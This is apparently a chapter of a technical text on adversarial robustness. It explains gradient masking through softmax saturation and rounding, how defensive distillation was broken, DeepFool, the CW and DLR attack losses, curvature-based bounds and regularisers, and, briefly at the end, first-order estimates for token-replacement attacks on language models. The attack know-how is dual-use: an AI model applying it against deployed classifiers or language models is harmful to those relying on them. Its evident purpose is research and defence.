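The loss gradient almost vanishes for a confident correct prediction but approaches the full margin gradient for a confident wrong one. At margins of 6 and −6, the model is equally confident and, if the margin is linear, equally far from the boundary, yet the gradient norms differ by a factor of about 400. They differ only because the loss uses the true label. If it used the predicted class instead, the margin gradient would be scaled by one minus the confidence in both cases, so confident errors would also have tiny gradients.

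The asymmetry also affects averages over a test set. Suppose a model classifies 95% of images correctly with a margin of 6 and the rest wrongly with a margin of −6, and $G$ is the same for all of them. The mean loss-gradient norm is 0.052$G$, and the wrong predictions account for about 95% of it. The mean here mostly reflects the error rate on clean images and contains little information about how easily an attacker could change the correct predictions.

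### Multiplying the logits by a constant

Multiplying all the logits of a two-class model by a positive number $s$ doesn't change which logit is largest, so every decision and the safe radius of every input stay the same. The margin $m$ becomes $sm$ and its gradient norm $G$ becomes $sG$, so the loss-gradient norm becomes $s\,\sigma(-sm)\,G$.

The table shows the result for an image with a margin of 2. If the margin is linear, a perturbation of size $2/G$ in the worst direction moves the image exactly to the boundary at every scale. The last two columns compare the linear estimate of the rise in loss along this path with the actual rise.

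| $s$ | Confidence | Loss-gradient norm | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.045$G$ | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119$G$ | 0.238 | 0.566 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000002$G$ | 0.00000004 | 0.693 |

Increasing $s$ from 1 to 10 makes the gradient norm almost six million times smaller, although the image stays the same distance from the boundary. The loss still rises to 0.693 at the boundary, but nearly all of the rise happens close to it, so the gradient at the original image doesn't reflect that rise.

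The gradient norm also falls when $s$ is small, because the logits change slowly. For this image, the norm peaks at about 0.139$G$, when $s$ is about 0.64. A very confident model and a very unconfident one can therefore both have a low norm.

Rescaling the logits can reverse how two images in the same model rank by loss-gradient norm. Suppose image A has a margin of 1 and a margin-gradient norm of 1, while image B has a margin of 4 and a margin-gradient norm of 8. If the margins are linear, the distances to the boundary are 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so B is easier to attack. But the loss-gradient norm is 0.269 for A and 0.144 for B, so A wrongly appears more vulnerable. After all the logits are divided by 10, the loss-gradient norms are 0.048 for A and 0.321 for B, which correctly ranks B as more vulnerable.

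The raw gradient norm therefore cannot, on its own, support the following comparisons:

- between two models whose logits have different typical sizes
- between two stages of training, if the model becomes more confident in the meantime
- between a model before and after someone rescales its logits to make its confidence more accurate
- between images on which one model has very different confidence, or between correct and wrong predictions

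The loss gradient is a valid measure of how a particular model's loss responds to a very small perturbation, but treating it as a measure of distance to the decision boundary is problematic.

This qualifies the close relation that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between average gradient norm and vulnerability. The relation held among the networks they trained, but multiplying one network's logits by 10 would change its average gradient norm without changing its vulnerability. Whether the norm rises or falls depends on the error rate. In the example with 95% accuracy, this rescaling would reduce the gradients of the correct predictions to almost nothing, but the gradients of the wrong predictions would grow tenfold and raise the overall mean from 0.052$G$ to 0.5$G$.

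Scaling the logits by $s$ also changes some related measures, even though it doesn't move the decision boundary. At a margin of 2, raising $s$ from 1 to 10 makes the largest Fisher eigenvalue about 500,000 times smaller, while the Jacobian norm of the logits becomes 10 times larger.

### How rounding stops an attack

In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would not weaken FGSM or PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, because these attacks use only the sign of each entry. With two classes, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is positive, so it leaves the signs unchanged. With more than two classes, rescaling changes the relative weights of the wrong classes, so it can change the gradient's direction as well as its size.

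Computers usually store these values as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent anything between 1 and about 1 − 0.00000006. At a margin of 20, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1. That class's weight in the gradient formula becomes zero, so the computed gradient no longer includes its logit, which is the one the attack most needs to lower. When the logit differences reach roughly 90 to 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes round to zero too. The whole gradient and its sign are then zero, so the attack does not change the input.

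Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Almost every entry of its loss gradient was exactly zero. They divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change the network's decisions, and ran 100 steps of PGD each time. PGD was ineffective on the original logits, and rescaling alone made its estimate of robustness much more accurate.

Changing the step size did not have the same effect. With the original logits and the cross-entropy loss, six versions of PGD and the self-adjusting APGD all measured a robust accuracy of 78.94%, compared with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. AutoAttack measured 40.22%, so an evaluation based only on the cross-entropy loss would have overstated the network's robustness to known attacks by almost a factor of two.

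### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues proposed, produced the same effect through training. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit by $T$ before computing the probabilities. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as $T = 100$.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives to every class for each training image, at the same temperature.
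3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities, again at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set to 1.

Defensive distillation was meant to produce a smoother classifier that overfits less, and early results suggested that it was more robust. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues' own attack, which alters a few pixels at a time, succeeded 91% of the time at $T = 1$, 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the method also protected against FGSM.

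Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the apparent protection to the temperature change in the last step. During training, the network must produce confident probabilities even though the softmax divides its logits by 100, so it learns logits about 100 times larger. After training, setting the temperature to 1 removes the division but keeps the large logits, as in the rescaling example with $s = 100$. The absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one.

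To restore the gradients, Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again while computing the attack. They also changed the attack to use softmax outputs and simplified its rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack made a distilled MNIST network assign a chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The original attack had succeeded on 0.45% of images. On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time, although Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison is not entirely fair because they adapted the attack to distilled networks.

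*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced three new attacks for different distance measures. All three found adversarial examples for every image tested on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example. Raising the temperature had made the older attack fail without moving adversarial examples further from the original images.

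Distillation may still have helped slightly. For randomly chosen target classes, the average $\ell_2$ distance was 1.76 for the ordinary MNIST network and 2.2 for the distilled one. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 0.33 and 0.60. Carlini and Wagner regard the added protection as marginal. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, but that is far less than the near-total protection the earlier attacks had suggested.

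Carlini and Wagner also attacked a distilled network without using its gradients. They created adversarial MNIST digits on an ordinary network and tested whether the same digits fooled a distilled one. They required the target class's logit to exceed all the others by a set margin, and a larger margin made the misclassification more confident. Nearly all the examples fooled another ordinary network at a margin of 20, and a distilled network at a margin of 40. The distilled network therefore had adversarial examples, whether or not its own gradients could be used to find them.

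Attacks can also fail because of rounding rather than saturation in the softmax. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, whose probability is close to zero, so the exact gradient should be large. The attack failed because a probability that has rounded to zero yields no usable gradient when a program computes the probability before taking its logarithm. Dividing the logits by $T$ fixed this attack but did not make FGSM effective, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

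### Dividing the margin by its gradient norm

Rescaling multiplies the margin and its gradient by the same number, so their ratio does not change. In the rescaling example, the ratio is $2/G$ for every $s$. For a linear two-class model, the ratio is exactly the distance to the boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended this idea to deep networks with many classes. If $c$ is the predicted class, the first-order estimate of the safe radius is

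$$\hat{r}(x) = \min_{k \neq c} \frac{z_c - z_k}{\|\nabla_x (z_c - z_k)\|_q}.$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation, as it is for the loss gradient. Like the safe radius, the formula uses the predicted class and can be computed without the true label.

The minimum matters because the class with the second-largest logit is not always the nearest. Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, and the gradient norm is 1 for the cat–dog difference and 6 for the cat–fox difference. The estimated distances are then 2 for dog and 0.5 for fox, so the least likely class is the easiest to reach. Checking every class requires the gradients of all the logits, which takes about $K$ backward passes instead of one.

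The estimate assumes that the logit differences remain linear all the way to the boundary. If they fall more steeply along the way, the true distance is shorter than the estimate, and if they level off, it can be longer, so the ratio at a single point is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance. A guarantee requires a limit on the gradient throughout a region around the image. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) estimates this limit by sampling.

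DeepFool reduces the error by repeating the calculation. It moves the image to the estimated boundary, computes the logits and gradients there, and continues until the predicted class changes. Because a step can end exactly on the boundary, it then enlarges the total perturbation by 2%. The final perturbation changes the predicted class, so its size is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that taking the shortest available step each time does not guarantee the smallest total perturbation.

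On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. FGSM was at a disadvantage because it limits the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ norm, and because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one perturbation size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than Szegedy and colleagues' method and took much less time.

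Carlini and Wagner's stronger $\ell_2$ attack showed that DeepFool could still overestimate the distance to the decision boundary considerably. For each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image, they took the easiest wrong class. DeepFool's average distance was 2.11 against 1.36 for their attack on MNIST, 0.85 against 0.17 on CIFAR-10, and 0.91 against 0.32 on ImageNet. Their attack also gives only an upper bound, so DeepFool's overestimate on CIFAR-10 was at least fivefold.

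### Attacking the logits directly

An attack can keep its iterative search and replace the cross-entropy loss with one that has no softmax. The simplest choice is the negative of the margin, known as the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i .$$

It is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, and its gradient has norm $G$ instead of $\sigma(-m)\,G$. High confidence therefore doesn't suppress it.

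Carlini and Wagner gave evidence that the logits are more useful for the search. On the straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its softmax probability therefore followed an S-shaped curve. The average gradient of a loss that used the softmax output was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example.

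This difference is a problem for attacks that minimise the size of the perturbation plus a constant times the loss. The constant has to be very large for the search to move away from the original image, but once the gradient has grown, the same constant makes the loss term far outweigh the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses, and the quality of the resulting adversarial examples varied by a factor of three.

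An attack that uses logits can still fail. Papernot and colleagues' pixel-changing attack originally used logit gradients but weighted every logit equally. If a class's logit rises from −100 to −90, its probability remains practically zero, yet this change could make the attack reject a useful pixel. Distillation enlarged all the logits, including these irrelevant changes, so the attack failed even though no gradient had vanished.

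The CW loss also still depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them by $s$ multiplies its gradient by $s$, so Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide the gradient again. They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to remove this dependence:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{m}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

Here $m$ is the margin, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat image with logits 4, 2 and 1, the DLR loss is −2/3. Multiplying the logits by 10, to 40, 20 and 10, leaves the loss unchanged because the scale cancels. Adding 10 to each, to get 14, 12 and 11, also leaves it unchanged because neither difference changes. After the perturbation that moved the logits to 2.9, 3.1 and 1, the loss is about 0.1, and a positive value means the prediction is wrong.

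The DLR loss needs at least three classes. With only two logits, a loss that is unchanged by shifting and rescaling them can depend only on which is larger, so it provides no useful gradient. The AutoAttack version that targets a chosen wrong class needs at least four classes. Its denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, because using the third alone would make the loss constant whenever the model is correct and the target class ranks third.

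Croce and Hein compared the three losses by running APGD on 43 models trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. The gap was much larger on one CIFAR-10 model, where robust accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy but zero under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. Across the models in the main evaluation, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack in AutoAttack.

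The DLR loss wasn't always the best choice. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, whose cross-entropy gradients had vanished, robust accuracy under APGD was about 40% with the CW loss and 44% with the untargeted DLR loss. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the three losses gave nearly the same results. Cross-entropy worked better than DLR on all six models with random components. Croce and Hein explain that an attack on such a model has to lower the probability of the correct class well below the point where the model misclassifies the input, or the next random draw may undo the error.

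AutoAttack has since become a common standard. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard used it to report the robust accuracy of more than 120 defences. The CW and DLR losses correct only for the effect of the softmax. Attacks that use them still depend on the gradients of the logits leading towards an adversarial example, which they may not do if the classifier is discontinuous or masks its gradients in some other way.

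## Curvature and the error of the linear estimate

The linear estimate treats the gradient as constant over the perturbation. In a deep network, the gradient usually changes as the input moves, even if the loss uses the logits directly. Curvature is the rate of this change, and it limits how far from an image the linear estimate stays accurate.

### The second-order term

The next term of the Taylor expansion accounts for a gradient that changes at a steady rate:

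$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta .$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of input values. Along a single direction, only a slope $a$ and a curvature $b$ matter, and a step of length $t$ changes the loss by about $at + \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$. The table uses a slope of 1 and a curvature of 20:

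| Step | Linear estimate | Second-order term | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The two terms are equal at $t = 2a/b$, which is 0.1 here. For longer steps the second-order term is larger, because it grows with the square of the step. At a step of 0.5, the linear estimate accounts for a sixth of the rise. If the curvature is negative, the linear estimate is too high instead.

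An image can have an adversarial example nearby even if the gradient at the image is exactly zero. Suppose that the margin of a two-class model is $3 - 50t^2$ at distance $t$ from an image. The model classifies the image correctly with a confidence of 0.953, and the gradient there is zero, but the prediction changes at a distance of about 0.245. Removing the softmax doesn't help, because the margin's gradient is also zero at the image. Dividing the margin by its gradient norm would give an infinite safe radius.

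### Curvature and the safe radius

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used the second-order expansion to bound the distance to an adversarial example. They considered two classes and assumed that the expansion is exact. Let $c$ be the rise in loss that changes the prediction, and let $\nu$ be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the most strongly curved direction. For a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $r$, the gradient term adds at most $\|g\|_2 r$ to the loss and the second-order term at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\nu r^2$. The prediction cannot change until their sum reaches $c$. Solving this quadratic equation gives a lower bound on the length $r^*$ of the smallest successful perturbation:

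$$r^* \ge \frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\right).$$

Moving straight along the most curved direction gives an upper bound of the same form, with the gradient's full norm replaced by its component in that direction.

If the gradient norm is 1 and the loss must rise by $c = 0.5$, the required distance is 0.5 without curvature. A curvature of $\nu = 20$ reduces the lower bound on that distance to 0.179. In this example, a training method that shrank the gradient to zero but left the curvature unchanged would raise the bound only to $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, or 0.224.

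The two bounds coincide when the gradient points in the most curved direction. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Even with a cosine of 0.43, the upper bound in the example is 0.203, close to the lower bound of 0.179.

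Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that more linear behaviour is beneficial. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Goodfellow and colleagues were concerned that a linear function of many inputs can have a very large gradient norm. In the bounds, more upward curvature brings adversarial examples closer when the gradient is held fixed.

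### Estimating and penalising curvature

For a CIFAR-10 image, the input Hessian has about 9.4 million entries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided computing it by comparing gradients at two points:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}.$$

This measures the curvature in a chosen direction $z$ and requires only one gradient besides the one at the image. A tiny step $h$ measures the curvature at the image itself, while a larger one measures how much the gradient changes over a distance relevant to attacks.

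Estimates at 100 test images showed that the Hessian of a ResNet-18's loss had only a few large eigenvalues, and that fine-tuning the network on adversarial examples reduced them sharply. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% with FGSM but 0.2% with 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, it was 61.0% with FGSM and 56.9% with PGD. When the loss is nearly linear, one gradient gives nearly the worst perturbation, so further steps add little.

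To test whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained for it directly. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), adds a penalty proportional to

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2 .$$

Averaging this quantity over random directions would estimate the overall size of the Hessian. Since most of the curvature lies in a few directions, CURE uses only one direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to unit length. The penalty takes two backward passes to compute, compared with around ten for a strong attack in adversarial training. CURE needs only 20 epochs of fine-tuning, starting from an ordinary network.

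A wide ResNet fine-tuned with CURE reached 41.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. CURE lowered clean accuracy from 94.6% to 83.1%. Increasing the attack to 100 steps reduced robust accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took these results as evidence against gradient masking. The results support the claim that reducing curvature improves robustness, but they don't fully isolate its effect because CURE's penalty may also have reduced the gradient norm.

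### The local linearity error

The curvature at an image can be as misleading as the gradient. In the earlier rescaling example, adding the second-order term improves the estimated rise in loss from 0.238 to 0.448, against an actual rise of 0.566. But multiplying the logits by 10 makes both the slope and the curvature at the image nearly zero, so the second-order estimate is about 0.0000005, while the actual rise is 0.693.

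Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead measured the largest error of the linear estimate anywhere within the perturbation limit. This is the local linearity error:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g^{\top}\delta \right| .$$

In the rescaled example, if the perturbation limit just reaches the decision boundary, the maximum loss within that limit is about 0.693. This includes the rise in loss that the first and second derivatives do not capture.

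Together with the gradient, this error bounds the change in loss. The proof has three steps:

1. Split the change into the linear estimate and a remainder: $L(x+\delta) - L(x) = g^{\top}\delta + \left[L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g^{\top}\delta\right]$.
2. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values.
3. By definition, the absolute value of the remainder is at most $\gamma(\epsilon, x)$ for every permitted perturbation.

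The result is

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |g^{\top}\delta| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

The gradient term is at most $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient. With a slope of 1, a curvature of 20 and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0. A step of 0.5 reaches this bound exactly. A step of −0.5 raises the loss by only 2.0, so the bound holds but is loose. The proof requires only that the gradient exists at $x$, and the perturbation need not be small.

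The search for the largest error may miss it, just as an attack may miss the worst perturbation, so measured values can be too low. Qin and colleagues searched with 50 gradient steps on CIFAR-10 training images. Networks trained against PGD with one or two steps had an error of around 10 and 0% robust accuracy under a strong attack. Networks trained with four or more steps had an error of around 0.1 and about 46% robust accuracy.

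Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, used a one-sided version of the error that counts only losses above the linear estimate and takes the maximum over all images. They showed that a model is safe within $\epsilon$ if the gradient term plus this error is less than the rise in loss needed for a mistake, so a small gradient is not sufficient on its own.

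### Training for local linearity

The local linearity regulariser (LLR) of Qin and colleagues adds both parts of the bound to the training loss, each with its own weight:

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x) + \mu\,|g^{\top}\delta^*| .$$

For each training image, a short search finds the perturbation $\delta^*$ at which the linear estimate is furthest from the true loss. Training then reduces both the error and the gradient term at that point. In practice, two search steps were enough for LLR to reach 44.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without the gradient term, whereas adversarial training with two steps reached 0%.

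Qin and colleagues also explained why reducing the error alone can work. If the logits are nearly linear, the remaining curvature comes from the softmax, which ties it to the gradient. For cross-entropy they derived

$$|g^{\top}\delta| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\gamma + e)}{p_y}},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $e$ is the error of a quadratic approximation that treats the logits as linear. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $e$ is negligible, the gradient term is at most 0.47 when $p_y$ is 0.9. When $p_y$ is 0.01, the limit is 4.5. The bound is weak for confident errors because their loss can be steep and almost straight. Including the gradient term still gave better results on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

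The following results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with wide ResNets that Qin and colleagues trained themselves. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images. The strong attack targets every wrong class in turn.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
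| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training was more accurate than LLR under the weaker attack but less accurate under the stronger one. Qin and colleagues attributed LLR's smaller drop in accuracy to its more linear loss. However, TRADES dropped even less without an explicit penalty on nonlinearity, so resistance to stronger attacks doesn't require such a penalty.

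On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same number of processors. This comparison used only 1,000 test images and left out the strongest attack because it required too much computation. At 16/255, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR had lower clean accuracy (51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training).

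The published robust accuracies of both methods held up fairly well under later attacks. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein measured at most 52.9% for LLR, compared with the published 52.81%. The wide CURE network fell from its published 41.4% to at most 38.5%, and a smaller one fell from 36.3% to at most 33.7%. CURE was also 4.3 points behind adversarial training in Qin and colleagues' matched comparison, which weakens the claim that the two are comparable.

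Later work applied the idea to one-step adversarial training, which takes less compute than multi-step training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalised the same kind of error to prevent a sudden loss of robustness during training. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, used a simple network and found that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent this loss but is not necessary.

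### Piecewise-linear networks

The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss has two parts, one from the softmax and one from the network:

$$H = J^{\top}\!\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right)J + \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x^2 z_k .$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of the logits. The first part is the input Fisher information matrix, so it depends on confidence and on the scale of the logits. The second part contains the curvature of the logits.

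In a ReLU network, the second part is zero at almost every input, because each logit is a linear function of the image as long as no unit switches on or off. The input space therefore divides into regions where each logit has a constant gradient. When a perturbation crosses the edge of a region, at least one unit switches and the gradient can jump.

Suppose that a unit switches on at a distance of 0.05 from an image, and that the margin along this direction is

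$$m(t) = 3 - 0.1\,t - 30\,\max(0,\, t - 0.05).$$

At the image, the margin falls at a rate of 0.1 and has no curvature, so the linear and second-order estimates of the distance to the boundary are both 30. Beyond the edge, the margin falls at a rate of 30.1 and reaches zero at a distance of about 0.15. Both estimates are too large by a factor of about 200, and the margin's derivatives at the image, of any order, contain no information about the edge.

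For this reason, Finlay and Oberman warn that a small gradient in a ReLU network doesn't guarantee a small loss nearby, and that PGD can then give a false impression of robustness. Comparing the gradients at two points a finite distance apart detects the edge only if the step between them crosses it. In the example, a step of 0.01 gives a curvature of zero and a step of 0.1 gives a curvature of 300. The local linearity error doesn't depend on a single step in this way, although the search for it may still miss a sharp change.

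### Smooth activation functions

Smooth activation functions replace ReLU's kink with a gradual bend. Softplus, $\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha u})$, is a common choice and approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. Its second derivative has a maximum value of $\alpha/4$. Qin and colleagues used softplus with $\alpha = 1$ because their regulariser assumes a smooth loss.

Smoothness also makes it possible to guarantee an upper limit on curvature. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combines limits for individual layers into one for the whole network. If no layer can increase the $\ell_2$ distance between two inputs, the network's limit is the sum of the layers' limits. The network's limit applies to every input, but it may be much larger than the curvature near any real image.

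Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested how sharply an activation function should bend. They used three families of functions with an adjustable $\alpha$, whose maximum second derivatives are $\alpha/4$ for softplus, $\alpha/2$ for Swish ($u/(1+e^{-\alpha u})$) and $\alpha$ for a more complex variant of Swish. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three versions of adversarial training and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255.

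Robust accuracy was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. This held for both datasets, for two network designs and for all three training methods. On CIFAR-10, the curves for the three families nearly coincided below a value of 15, although they differed when plotted against $\alpha$. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Activation | Maximum second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
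|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite at the kink | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Swish, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Swish, $\alpha = 14$ | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Softplus, $\alpha = 28$ | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |

Changing $\alpha$ alone improved Swish by 6.7 percentage points. However, the maximum second derivative does not explain every difference. ELU's value is higher than GELU's and closer to the recommended range, but its robust accuracy was 8.6 points lower. Yu, Su and Zhu also trained only one network per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

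They attributed the lower end of the range to limited expressiveness, meaning that networks with a weak bend behave almost linearly. But in all three families, a unit with parameter $\alpha$ is equivalent to one with $\alpha = 1$ whose input is $\alpha$ times larger and whose output is $\alpha$ times smaller. Rescaling the weights and biases can turn a network with one value of $\alpha$ into an identical network with another, so the value of $\alpha$ cannot limit what a network can represent. Its effect must come from training, for example through the initial weights or the penalty on large ones.

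The study provides little direct evidence about the input loss surface. To explain the upper end of the range, Yu, Su and Zhu measured second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, in networks trained without adversarial examples. These derivatives were smallest when the activation function's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) had found that low-curvature activations largely prevent the loss of robustness on test images that often occurs late in adversarial training. The two findings are compatible, because an activation can reduce overfitting and still give lower robust accuracy overall.

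### A quadratic bound in the logits

The softmax part of the curvature has a fixed limit. Whatever the probabilities are, the largest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$ is at most 1/2. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, used this limit to bound the loss after a perturbation changes the logits by $\Delta$:

$$L(z+\Delta) \le L(z) + (p-y)^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta\|_2^2 .$$

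For the cat image, the perturbation changed the logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 2.9, 3.1 and 1. The original loss is 0.17, the linear term is 0.30 and the quadratic term is 0.61, so the bound is 1.07. The actual loss is 0.86, whereas the linear estimate alone gives 0.47.

This bound holds for changes of any size and for ReLU networks, because it expands the loss in the logits rather than the pixels. But computing $\Delta$ requires running the network on the perturbed image, so the bound limits the loss only for that perturbation.

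You and Lee proposed minimising the bound during adversarial training in place of the loss on the perturbed image, without changing how the perturbation is chosen. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

| Perturbation used in training | Clean accuracy, usual loss → bound | Robust accuracy, usual loss → bound |
|---|---|---|
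| 10 steps of PGD | 81.53% → 80.24% | 48.33% → 49.91% |
| One step, strong noise (N-FGSM) | 81.21% → 80.76% | 45.17% → 47.00% |
| One step, penalty for misaligned gradients (FGSM-GA) | 82.93% → 79.75% | 45.75% → 47.33% |
| One step, starting from earlier perturbations (FGSM-PGI) | 81.48% → 80.45% | 48.41% → 48.35% |
| One step, random start (FGSM-RS) | 84.32% → 71.13% | 43.34% → 38.48% |

The bound usually improved robust accuracy by one or two points and slightly lowered clean accuracy. With FGSM-RS, it greatly lowered both. You and Lee suggest that FGSM-RS often produces poor perturbations, so that training smooths the loss in the wrong places. A version that gradually returns to the usual loss preserved more clean accuracy in most cases, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered the robust accuracy of a larger network trained with another linearity penalty from 22.92% to 18.64%.

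The benefit also shrank as perturbations grew. With PGD, using the bound throughout training raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points at 4/255 but by only 0.7 at 16/255. You and Lee attribute this to the widening gap between the bound and the actual loss.

You and Lee measured curvature with respect to the input, which Yu, Su and Zhu did not. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged across 1,000 test images, was generally smaller after training with the bound. This fits their explanation that the method flattens the input loss surface. But these eigenvalues, like the gradient norm, depend on the scale of the logits, so a change in confidence could account for part of the reduction.

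### Replacing tokens in text

Text is the extreme case, because there are no small perturbations. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, but only the embeddings of real tokens can occur in the input. Replacing one token with another moves the embedding from $v_a$ to $v_b$ in a single jump. If $g$ is the gradient at that position, the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

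$$(v_b - v_a)^{\top} g .$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token text has about a million possible single-token replacements. Computing the linear estimate for all of them takes one backward pass and a matrix multiplication, while computing the true losses would take about a million forward passes.

The jump is often too long for the estimate to be accurate. Suppose that the loss is exactly quadratic along the line to each of two candidate tokens:

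| Candidate | Length of jump | Slope | Curvature | Estimated rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 1.2 | 0.075 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The estimate ranks A far above B, but B changes the loss much more. In an image, a smaller limit on the perturbation would reduce this error. In text, the distance between two tokens is fixed, so the error remains.

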